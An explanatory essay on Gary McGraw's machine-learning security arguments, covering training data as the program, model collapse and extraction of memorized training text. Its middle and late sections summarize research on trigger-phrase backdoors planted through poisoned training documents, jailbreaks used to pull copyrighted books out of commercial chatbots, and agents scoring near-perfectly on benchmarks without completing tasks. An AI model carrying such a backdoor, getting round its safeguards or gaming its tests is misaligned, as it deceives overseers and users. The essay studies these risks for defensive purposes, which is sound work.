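# Gary McGraw on training data as the program and on "data feudalism" in large language models

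## From software security to machine-learning security, 2019 to 2020

Gary McGraw is a computer scientist who helped found software security, the discipline of designing programs that resist attack. Since 2019 he has worked on the security of machine learning, in which a computer derives its behavior from examples instead of written instructions. He argues that these examples largely determine what the system does, so engineers should examine training data as closely as source code. He has also warned since 2019 that trained models leak their training data. In 2024 he and his co-authors argued that a few companies now hold the data needed to build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and that everyone else depends on those companies. They call this "data feudalism".

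McGraw makes these arguments through the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a research group he co-founded in Virginia in 2019. The later work builds on the method and the view of data in BIML's first major report, from January 2020.

### McGraw's career and interests

McGraw came to security from artificial intelligence. He earned his doctorate at Indiana University in 1995 under the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, working on how a program could identify the style of a few letters and design the rest of the alphabet to match. In a 2024 interview he told Rik Farrow that his first publication, in 1989, was about a recurrent neural network, a design that Google's translation system still used in 2016.

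McGraw joined the software firm Cigital in 1995 to work on a US defense research grant, by his own account knowing nothing about security. The project was to find buffer overflows (bugs that let an attacker write past the end of a region of memory) automatically, and it led to early tools that scan source code for security flaws without running it. His books from those years include *Java Security* (1996, with Edward Felten), *Building Secure Software* (2001, with John Viega) and *Software Security* (2006). Their recurring advice is to build security in from the start, because adding it later works badly. Synopsys bought Cigital in 2016, and he retired from Synopsys in January 2019.

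McGraw and three associates founded BIML almost immediately. He told Farrow that he had wondered how machine learning had changed in thirty years, began reading research papers, and concluded that the people building deep neural networks knew nothing about security. He compared the field with software in the early 1990s in The Parallax's *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)*, from June 2019. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 for the research.

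McGraw, Bonett and colleagues (2019), in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, announced three lines of work: a taxonomy of known attacks, a hypothesis about how models represent what they learn, and a risk analysis of a typical system. The taxonomy sorts attacks into six categories by aim (manipulating the system or extracting secrets from it) and target (the input, the training data or the model). They also complained that researchers studied models and neglected data, even though much of the field's recent progress came from larger data sets and faster processors.

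McGraw has commercial interests in this area. His July 2026 vita lists current seats on the technical advisory boards of Starseer (since 2026), which builds tools for observing and intervening inside neural networks, and Vaultree (since 2024), which works on encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting them. His business page also lists an active investment in Protopia AI, whose product works on the data that go into AI systems, and he chaired that company's technical advisory board in 2022 and 2023. He earlier chaired the board of another AI firm, Calypso AI. Vaultree and Protopia AI stand to gain if customers accept that data are the weak point of AI, but McGraw had published that view by January 2020, two years before he joined either board.

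### How engineers train a model

In *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, McGraw (2022) uses triangles to explain the difference between programming and training. A programmer writes an instruction to look for three intersecting line segments, whereas an engineer using machine learning gives the model several triangles and hopes it solves the problem in a reasonable way.

The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a learning algorithm runs an example through the model, compares the result with the desired one, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It does this over the whole training set, often many times. Whatever the model has learned about triangles is stored in these numbers, which came from the examples, rather than in any line of code.

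Developers train a language model the same way, using text. The examples are passages, and the desired result is the next word or fragment of a word. Nobody has to label anything, because the next word is already in the text, so developers can train on enormous scrapes of the internet. McGraw described two further stages to Farrow. In fine-tuning, people show the model what output they want for a given input, and training continues from its existing weights. Developers then write prompts that steer the model's replies without changing it deeply.

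The product is a foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and that others use to build applications. Few organizations can afford to make one. McGraw and Farrow discussed an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $63 million to make, almost all of it for computing. A hospital or bank that adapts such a model takes no part in the initial training, which is the most expensive stage, and inherits whatever data the makers used.

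### What an architectural risk analysis adds to testing

McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020), in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, compare machine-learning security to software security in the mid-1990s. At that time, hackers found bugs in everyday software, the press covered each one breathlessly, and vendors fixed it and waited for the next. Security engineers came to call this "penetrate and patch", and the industry took years to accept that the underlying problem was badly designed software. McGraw and colleagues argue that machine learning had started on the same cycle, with several spectacular theoretical attacks drawing the same kind of coverage over the previous few years while the security of the systems themselves received little attention.

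An architectural risk analysis starts from the design. The analyst draws the system as a set of parts with information flowing between them, works out what could go wrong at each part, ranks the risks and proposes controls.

A team that tests an image classifier with every known trick input learns how it responds to those inputs, but not whether a stranger altered some of the training pictures a year earlier or how the classifier would respond to a trick invented next year. "You cannot pen test your way to security," McGraw told Farrow, referring to penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a system to find its holes. An analyst working from a design diagram would come across the training pictures because the diagram includes them. But somebody has to run experiments to find out how likely an attack on them is and how much damage it would do.

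McGraw puts code review first and architectural analysis second for ordinary software, but he starts with the architecture for machine learning. He explained in Dark Reading's *Expert Insights* that most of the risk in machine learning lies in the data, where a reviewer reading code will not see it.

### The nine components

Real systems differ, so McGraw and colleagues analyzed a generic one with nine parts. They mapped it onto Google's neural translation system, the software behind Google Translate, to show that the scheme fits an actual product. The last column below gives one of the risks they list for each part.

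| Component | In Google's translation system | An example of a risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data in the world | Google's internal collections, including Wikipedia articles and news sites | An attacker tampers with a public source |
| 2. Dataset assembly | Software pairs sentences in two languages and splits words into smaller pieces | Conversion to a simpler character set strips the accents from Spanish |
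| 3. Datasets | A training set and a test set | The two sets are so alike that the test hides the model's faults |
| 4. Learning algorithm | One network encodes the source sentence, another produces the translation, and an "attention" module links them | Nobody can reproduce the published results |
| 5. Evaluation | Engineers train until the system scores consistently on BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality | The test material does not resemble what users will enter |
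| 6. Inputs | Sentences in the source language | An attacker crafts an input that causes an error |
| 7. Model | Settings chosen by engineers and millions of learned parameters | A model reused from elsewhere contains hidden behavior |
| 8. Inference algorithm (runs the trained model on new input) | The Google Translate interface | Confidence scores help an attacker refine a malicious input |
| 9. Outputs | Sentences in the target language | An attacker alters the output on its way to the user |

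Three of the nine parts come before any learning. Outsiders also know least about these parts, and even in this well-documented case, Google did not make all its data sources clear. McGraw and colleagues observe that data sources are the part of the system most remote from its behavior, yet perhaps the easiest for an attacker to manipulate unnoticed. Much training material comes from poorly protected public places, and an attacker who reaches it there first does not need to break into the finished system.

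### Seventy-eight risks and a top ten

McGraw and colleagues identified 78 risks, ten of which belong to the system as a whole and the rest to particular components. Their main conclusion is that data are the most important thing to consider in securing a machine-learning system. They present this as a belief and say they are going out on a limb. They also consider the learning algorithm a far smaller risk than the data used to train, test and operate the system.

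The report uses "data" broadly. Its discussion of raw data includes test inputs, the material that users enter during operation, and even the model's own parameters. The 2020 claim is therefore broader than the later one about training data, and easier to defend, since little in a machine-learning system falls outside that definition.

The top ten gives a more definite picture. *The Top 10 Risks of Machine Learning Security* (2020) brought the list to readers of the magazine *Computer* that June. Four of the ten concern data directly:

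- Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training data to change what the model does.
- Data confidentiality, because sensitive material becomes part of the model during training and an attacker may get it out again.
- Data trustworthiness, which covers unsuitable sources, unreliable sensors and records of uncertain origin.
- Encoding integrity, where the engineers' own filtering and conversion of the data distort what the model learns.

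Two others depend on data less directly. Online system manipulation affects systems that keep learning while in use, so an attacker's inputs become training data. Overfitting occurs when a model memorizes its training set and fails on anything new. The remaining four are adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that cause an error), attacks that pass from a base model to the systems built on it, results that nobody can reproduce, and tampering with output. Adversarial examples are first on the list, although McGraw and colleagues think these get so much attention that people overlook everything else.

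The report's top ten risks include both deliberate attacks and flaws that well-meaning engineers introduce by mistake. In one example of such a flaw, an image classifier receives each photograph's metadata along with the image. If the dogs in the training set come from high-resolution stock photography and the cats from Facebook memes, the model will probably sort by metadata rather than by the animals' appearance. Another example is a rumor, repeated by McGraw and colleagues, that Google once trained Google Translate on web pages the system itself had translated. Neither example involves an attack, so a penetration tester looking for break-ins could easily miss both.

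### A catalogue by experts

The 2020 report is a reasoned catalogue of risks, based on published research and its authors' own experience. They ran no experiment to measure how often each risk occurs or how much harm it does. They admit that they did the work mostly to organize their own thinking, and they recommend a separate analysis for every real design. But they also expect that risks in the generic system will almost certainly apply to any specific one, which goes too far. A model that stops learning before release, as most did in 2020, cannot be subject to online manipulation in the form they describe.

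The same caution applies to the one number McGraw has attached to the claim about data. In Dark Reading he wrote that the datasets on which a system trains, tests and operates account for 60% or more of overall security risk. He called this his view and showed no calculation. The catalogue's first three components hold 28 of its 78 risks, or 36%, so a count does not produce his figure either. The learning algorithm alone has 11 risks, more than either dataset assembly or the datasets. The ranking of data above algorithms rests on the authors' sense of how serious each risk is, which a count cannot confirm or refute.

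Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modeling, which is closely related to architectural risk analysis, reviewed the report in *Threat Model Thursday*. He welcomed it as an important step but found the list hard to use. Some risks overlap, such as confidentiality and storage, while others differ in kind, with attackers' actions, accidents and legal consequences all on the same list. He called the result "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool", and noted that someone could test how well engineers work with it. He also named the list the BIML-78, and BIML adopted the name.

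The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) applied the same method to large language models in 2024, and McGraw still objects to testing as a substitute for design. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) likens AI security today to software security in 1998, when the industry thought mainly about buffer overflows and penetration testing. McGraw told Fortune (2026) that current benchmarks measure how well AI systems perform security tasks, not how secure the systems are. In *On AI Security* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the BIML paper a "good report".

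The paper's history of software security ends with the Building Security In Maturity Model, a survey of company practice that McGraw helped start in 2009. McGraw writes in *BSIMM* that the survey reflects what organizations do and is not a how-to guide. It cannot by itself show that firms that analyze their designs have fewer break-ins, so the software precedent is weaker support than it first appears. For now, BIML advises adopting good assurance processes and cleaning up training data. The advice on assurance is close to the business of Starseer, which sells "AI Runtime Assurance" and had announced McGraw's appointment to its board in February 2026. In recommending cleaner training data, BIML returns to the judgment about data that it published in 2020.

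## Why McGraw treats training data as source code

BIML's 2020 report ranked data above algorithms as a source of risk but barely explained why. McGraw, Geer and Figueroa (2024) gave a fuller argument in *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off*, published that July in the online magazine Lawfare. Dan Geer is a veteran security specialist and a senior fellow at In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Harold Figueroa co-founded BIML and worked on the 2020 report.

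### From HOW to WHAT

McGraw uses the words HOW and WHAT to distinguish programming from training. A programmer writes down the steps for doing a task, which are the HOW. Nobody can write down adequate steps for recognizing a tiger in a photograph, but photographs of tigers, which are the WHAT, are easy to collect. When an engineer trains a machine on enough of them, the machine "in some sense becomes the WHAT", though the engineer still does not know HOW it recognizes a tiger.

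The same learning algorithm will produce a tiger recognizer or a tumor recognizer depending on the pictures it is trained on. So McGraw and colleagues conclude that what matters more is "not source code but source data". A fair summary is that the data are the program, though the essay's closest wording is "The model becomes the data."

In Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024), McGraw said that engineers should start by finding out where the training data came from. He said any knowledge of its origins helps because nobody knows how the finished model works.

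The essay also calls the software "beside the point", which is too strong. McGraw had told Farrow that nobody could run the obvious test, training two large language models on different data and comparing them, because each would cost over $100 million. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller version of that test at Meta. The researchers trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters with one standard procedure and varied the mixture of text. The mixture strongly affected how well the models predicted new text, as McGraw would expect. But the best mixture also depended on model size, which is a design decision and not a property of the data.

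### What engineers can do with code and with data

McGraw and his co-authors list several practices that careful software builders apply to source code but almost nobody applied to training data in 2024. For example, builders keep every tool that turned the code into a finished product, so they can rebuild an old version exactly and find the cause of a fault that appears after release. Security engineers call this forensic readiness. The table compares source code and training data on the essay's points and includes some of the tools that now exist for data.

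| Task | Source code | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Curation | Programmers write or choose each part, and colleagues review changes | Automatic filters do most of the work, because web collections are too big to read |
| Version control | Systems such as Git record every change, its author and its date | DVC, an open-source tool, records versions of a dataset; Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, keeps dated snapshots |
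| Vulnerability scanning | Scanners search for patterns that are known to be dangerous | Detectors look for machine-written text, duplicates or personal details |
| Rebuilding an old version | Needs the old code and the old build tools | Needs the same data in the same order, the training software and a great deal of computing |
| Tracing a fault | A debugger follows the failure back to a line | OLMoTrace finds training passages that match a model's output word for word |

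OLMoTrace comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. It works only because the institute publishes the training data of its OLMo models along with the tools that built them, a practice that McGraw, Geer and Figueroa had praised. A matching passage gives an investigator a useful lead but does not prove that the passage caused the output. In 2023, a group of researchers called the Data Provenance Initiative traced the sources and licenses of more than 1,800 text datasets. Most were deliberately assembled collections, which are much easier to document than a scrape of the whole web.

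Scanning is the least developed of the five. *SynthSentry* (2026) presents a detector for finding machine-written text in a training set whose documents are unlabeled, which earlier research on such contamination had given no method for doing. Detectors of this kind still make many mistakes. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested five detectors and found that one of them, Binoculars, caught only 15% of the machine-written text in languages other than English. None of these tools can flag the passages in training data that will make the finished model misbehave, as a code scanner does for code.

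### How little poison it takes

McGraw's claim about integrity is that whoever can alter the training data can alter the system. The best test of this so far is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were designed to create a backdoor, so that the model would behave normally until a particular phrase appeared in its input and then produce gibberish.

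The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues found that success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

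The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its data, or fewer than two tokens per million. For the smallest model, the share was 0.0035%. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model's training set contained about 155 million documents. A team that read 100,000 of them at random would then have roughly a 15% chance of seeing any of the 250.

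This strongly supports McGraw on one point. A tiny part of the data can add a behavior that ordinary testing will miss because testers don't know the trigger phrase, much as one malicious line can compromise a large program. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

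The evidence is weaker on how much damage an attacker could do to a commercial product. The researchers chose gibberish largely because it is easy to measure, and the other behavior they tested in the first stage of training was a switch from English to German. They did not check whether a backdoor planted at that stage would survive the safety training that companies apply afterward, and the results of earlier studies conflict. Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor. The researchers also left the filtering of data before training to future work, and a filter might well catch documents full of gibberish. They tested no models near the size of today's leading ones.

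### Recursive pollution

Unlike poisoning, the top risk on BIML's 2024 list for large language models needs no attacker. In what BIML calls recursive pollution, models make mistakes, people publish the output, and developers scrape it to train the next models. McGraw told Farrow it was like the howl of a guitar held too close to its amplifier. In Decipher's *Q&A* he described it as cutting the tails off a bell curve, so that common material survives but the rare and subtle material that medical experts argue about disappears.

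There is now a good deal of evidence that machine-written text is getting into the supply of training data. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for errors in the software that detects such text. They found that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, and that the share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, which include Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia. A developer who favors well-connected sites will therefore collect less of this text. The study did not count errors, however, and a page that somebody edited with a chatbot may contain none.

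It is harder to say what such text does to later models. The best-known answer comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* defines model collapse as a process in which each generation of models pollutes the training set of the next. Rare cases disappear first. Suppose that one sentence in 10,000 mentions a certain disease, and that the next model trains on 10,000 sentences sampled from the current one. On average one of them will mention the disease, but there is a 37% chance that none will. If none does, then in the simplest mathematical version of the process, no later model will mention the disease.

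In their main experiment, the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a small, 125-million-parameter language model on text produced by its predecessor. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model, trained on real data, scored 34, and later generations did 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance degraded only slightly.

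That second result pointed toward the main objection. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues observed that most earlier experiments discarded the old data at every generation, whereas the internet keeps its old pages when new ones appear. They trained series of small language models both ways. The models got steadily worse when new text replaced the old data, but not when it was added to the old data.

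They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. If synthetic data replace the old data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows linearly. If the data accumulate, the error added in round *i* shrinks as 1/*i*², and the total never exceeds about 1.65 times the first round's error. This limit depends on keeping the real data. If the training set grows but is purely synthetic, the added error shrinks only as 1/*i*, and the total has no upper limit.

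The language models in this study had at most 125 million parameters, and their "real" data were children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. In a parallel experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline without stopping it. The later models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses, which is close to the loss of tails that worries McGraw.

Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. They think developers can avoid the catastrophic versions by following ordinary good practice, but they consider the loss of rare data a real threat. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation study, so this paper is not an independent assessment of it.

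Kang and colleagues at Meta added evidence from larger models. When they mixed one-third machine-rephrased web pages with two-thirds ordinary ones, training reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster at larger data budgets. Textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch did worse, and mixtures containing it showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. Rephrased pages may have done better because they keep the content of the original web pages. The study tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so the effects of ten rounds remain unknown from this work.

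Publications from 2026 have not settled how much human text is enough to prevent model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), theorists have proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop additional data from improving a model, but this does not show that models get steadily worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that sufficient human data can prevent collapse but small fixed shares of real data do not, and it treats the amount required as an open problem. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the standard remedy is to keep anchoring the training set in real human data.

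*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from one another and draws a distinction more useful to a security engineer: whether a model stays sound depends on whether unstable sources feed into it, directly or through other models. A model can train entirely on synthetic text and stay sound if the model that wrote the text drew only on stable sources. If that holds for commercial systems, a developer needs to track where each piece of text came from rather than simply ban machine-written text. That need for provenance supports McGraw's larger position, even though the finding contradicts his essay's rule that "Machine learning systems should not eat their own output".

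McGraw raised the problem with Gadi Evron, who runs an AI security company, on an episode of the Silver Bullet Security Podcast that the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning released on March 2, 2026. By then he was calling the result "beigeification", and he complained that academics study the final collapse but neglect the damage that comes before it. Evron replied, "I think it will solve itself." He argued that any company that ignores the problem will fall behind, because so much money is at stake and so many competitors are waiting for an opening. McGraw doubted this because bland products often sell best, and he gave television as an example.

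Evron is probably right about faults that customers notice. Meta, for example, has spent heavily on experiments to find out which synthetic text helps. Competition is less likely to correct the loss of rare information, since few customers will notice that an unusual diagnosis no longer appears in a model's answers.

### Where the comparison with code fails

A programmer can work out what a line of code will do by reading it, because a compiler translates each instruction by fixed rules, but the effect of a training document also depends on the other documents, the order of training and the model. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a reviewer who read any one of the poisoned documents could not have known whether the attack would work, because that depended on how many others there were.

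McGraw accepts much of this. When Farrow suggested that labeling the sources of data would not help, McGraw answered that labels would give some idea of what the machine had become, but "it wouldn't be an explainability kind of thing". The Lawfare essay also warns readers not to attach meaning to individual parameters. Provenance can show an investigator which sources went into a model and whether someone tampered with them, but not how the model will answer a question. Source code often does show how a program will respond to an input.

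A newer difficulty comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method prominent with its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek took a model already trained on text and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model produced many attempts, a program scored them, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. During this stage, an early version called R1-Zero went from about 16% to more than 70% on a US high-school mathematics competition without any worked solutions to imitate. Other leading developers now train their reasoning models in broadly similar ways.

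Much of what such a model does comes from the scoring rule, which an engineer can't find by inspecting scraped text. McGraw could answer that the problems and the model's own attempts are data too. BIML's 2020 definition of data is broad enough to include them, but a claim that broad gives an engineer less guidance about where to look. The scoring program is ordinary source code, and a mistake in it can teach the model to exploit that mistake, so some of the code review that McGraw's essay sets aside becomes important again. The scorer also adds information from outside the model, which may be why this kind of training on a model's own output improves it.

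The essay also claims that a language model's output only appears to result from logic and reasoning. Mathematical proofs by AI are strong evidence against this. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with full written proofs. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimization, described a much harder case in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). OpenAI had released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a major open problem in that field, and it passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. The argument about data does not depend on the claim about reasoning, because a model that can prove theorems could still contain a backdoor that somebody planted in its training text.

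### Cleaning up the "WHAT piles"

*No Security Meter for AI*, a May 2026 paper from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), turns the HOW and WHAT argument into advice. BIML mainly argues against the idea that a company can secure an AI system by maximizing its benchmark score. It notes that publishing a benchmark often contaminates it, since the questions can end up in the next model's training data. It also cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that an agent could get near-perfect scores on eight prominent AI agent benchmarks without completing a single task. BIML's advice about training data is "cleaning up our WHAT piles". The abstract for a BIML talk by McGraw at Purdue University, scheduled for November 2026, repeats this advice.

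The poisoning results support the recommendation, because testers will rarely find a backdoor if they don't know its trigger. But McGraw has not explained how to clean data at the scale of the web. In 2024 he asked Farrow what "clean" even means, and the Lawfare essay called the task "perhaps ultimately undoable". He told Decipher that someone would first have to decide what is right and wrong, which would take philosophers and many arguments.

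The advice is easier to follow for a smaller collection. The essay's example is medical pathology, where specialists have selected and checked data with good results. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on 10,000 of its own reports can record where each one came from, restrict who may change them and have people read a large share, though this doesn't clean the data used to train the original model.

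## Leakage and extraction of training data

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patients' reports also risks the model disclosing them. In 2020, McGraw and colleagues included data confidentiality in their top ten risks, warning that attackers can extract sensitive training data indirectly, through normal use of the model. They also noted legal risks, since public sources may contain copyrighted or even criminal material, and people may have a right to have their data deleted, for example under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They argued that training always encodes its input in the model "in some way", so deleting the data may require retraining from scratch, which is often infeasible, and the model's weights may themselves be legally encumbered.

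For the confidentiality claim they cited a 2017 paper by Reza Shokri and others, which showed how to tell whether a particular record was in a training set. McGraw cited the same paper when he repeated the warning in a July 2023 talk, although researchers had by then extracted the training text itself. In 2024 Farrow told him about a talk by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who had recovered almost exact copies of paintings from image generators. Farrow supposed that the same could be done with text, and McGraw replied, "He totally can, and he does it in a paper." McGraw did not discuss how often such attacks succeed or on what kind of text, which later studies have measured.

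### Membership, extraction and influence

Shokri's attack, membership inference, shows only that a record was in the training set, but that can still be harmful. If the data came from an HIV clinic, membership reveals a patient's diagnosis. Extraction recovers the text of the record. A document can also influence a model without being exposed in either way. For example, a model may learn from thousands of discharge letters how such letters usually read without containing a recoverable sentence from any of them.

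*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) compares membership inference with extraction on models the researchers trained themselves. Membership inference was always easier. In some cases it scored 0.97 (0.5 is chance) on models from which they could extract nothing. But it became harder as the training set grew. Their formula, which they checked on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, predicts a score of 0.5 for any model trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, and they say all contemporary language models meet that threshold. The standard form of the attack should therefore fail on an average document in a large model's training set, though an unusual or often repeated document may still be exposed.

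The 2020 statement that training always encodes its input is true of influence. It does not follow that anyone can get the input back.

### From GPT-2 to whole books

Carlini and colleagues (2021) gave the classic demonstration on text in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, selected 1,800 samples that looked memorized, and confirmed that 604 were verbatim training data. Some contained people's names and contact details, and some of the extracted text appeared in only one training document.

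Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extended this to ChatGPT in 2023. Developers train a chatbot to converse instead of continuing whatever text it receives, which tends to hide what it has memorized. The researchers found that a simple repetitive prompt undid this effect and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. They counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens, or roughly 38 words, exactly matched text in a large collection that OpenAI had probably used. McGraw described the same trick to Farrow as a way to undo a model's safety training, but did not mention that it also exposed training data.

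Neither study showed how much of a particular book a model had stored. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. At small steps through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding standard, because even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005).

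Most of the models had memorized little of most books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, for which passages that met the standard covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Starting from the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the researchers got the model to generate a nearly exact copy of the entire book. But the model had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books on which Meta had trained it. Memorization also varied between developers, with Llama 3.1 70B yielding 49% of *The Alchemist* and models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba yielding 4% and 6%.

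Morris and colleagues object that a model can sometimes output a string it has never seen, so output alone does not prove memorization. Cooper and colleagues tested for this by running their method on books published after Llama's training ended. In one 2025 novel, no passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations reached even a trillionth of the probability they required. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the *Harry Potter* result.

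Commercial chatbots have safeguards that downloadable models lack. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots in August and September 2025, using 13 books and counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 without circumventing any safeguard. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 required a jailbreak, an input designed to get around a model's restrictions. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, and GPT-4.1 produced 4%, refusing to continue after the first chapter.

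These figures are close to a worst case. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorized and reported the best run for each, yet most of their experiments still recovered 10% or less. They used different settings for each system, so the results cannot be used to rank the four companies. But they do show that safeguards on a commercial product do not reliably keep memorized text from coming out.

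### How much a model can store

A model's size limits how much it can memorize. Morris and colleagues estimated the limit by training small models on random tokens. Random data contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, as one version of Llama 3 was, the arithmetic is:

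- Capacity: 8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.
- Training text: 15 trillion × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes.

At four bytes per token, a rough figure for uncompressed English, the text is about 17,000 times the capacity. Compression narrows the gap, but Morris and colleagues put the same 15 trillion tokens at about 7 terabytes on disk, which is still more than 1,900 times the capacity.

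The calculation assumes that a figure measured on models of at most 20 million parameters holds for one 400 times larger, and that a model stores real text about as efficiently as random tokens. Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and a similar random-data experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8. The conclusion holds under all these estimates, because even if every bit of the weights held training text, the model's 32 gigabytes on disk would be less than half a percent of 7 terabytes.

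Yet 3.6 gigabytes can hold many particular texts. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so at one byte per character, that space could fit some 13,000 books of its length if the model stored nothing else. A model can therefore contain a few famous novels and almost nothing of most others.

How often a text is repeated in the training data largely determines whether a model memorizes it. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models they tested, from four developers, had all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both passages contain famous quotations that appear widely online. Morris and colleagues removed every duplicate from their training text, and once the dataset was large enough, extraction succeeded no more often on training passages than on passages outside the training data.

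McGraw's line "The model becomes the data" is a fair description of where a model's behavior comes from, but it overstates how much of the training data the model contains. By the estimate above, an 8-billion-parameter model can store about 0.05% of its compressed training text.

Ten thousand hospital reports of 500 words each come to about 30 megabytes, less than 1% of that model's estimated capacity, and Morris and colleagues found that models with enough capacity memorized small datasets completely. They trained their models from scratch, whereas the hospital's model would already have used its capacity on other material, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the confidentiality warning of 2020 probably applies more strongly to a small private collection used several times in training than to a typical web page.

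### Defenses and their costs

Removing duplicates before training is the cheapest defense, and it also saves computing on repeated text. Removing all of them is hard because the same quotation can appear on thousands of otherwise different pages. Morris and colleagues cut text from FineWeb, a web collection whose makers had already removed duplicates, into 64-token sequences and found that 1% to 2% were still duplicates. Removing duplicate documents also misses text repeated within a single document, such as some of the text that Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2.

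Differential privacy guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any one example can affect the outcome of training. The training software limits how far each example can move the weights, then adds random noise. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Apart from a tiny probability of failure, any given outcome of training is at most e^ε times as likely with a particular example as without it. If ε is 2, the factor is about 7.4. Training this way produces a weaker model. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start, and said that it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers each example separately, so it gives little protection to a text that appears in thousands of them.

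Commercial developers rely heavily on refusals and output filters, which block text that matches protected material. These measures are inexpensive and don't require retraining the model from scratch, but they leave the memorized text in the model, and anyone who downloads open weights can run the model without the filter. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results in September 2025. When they checked 90 days later, the method still worked on some systems.

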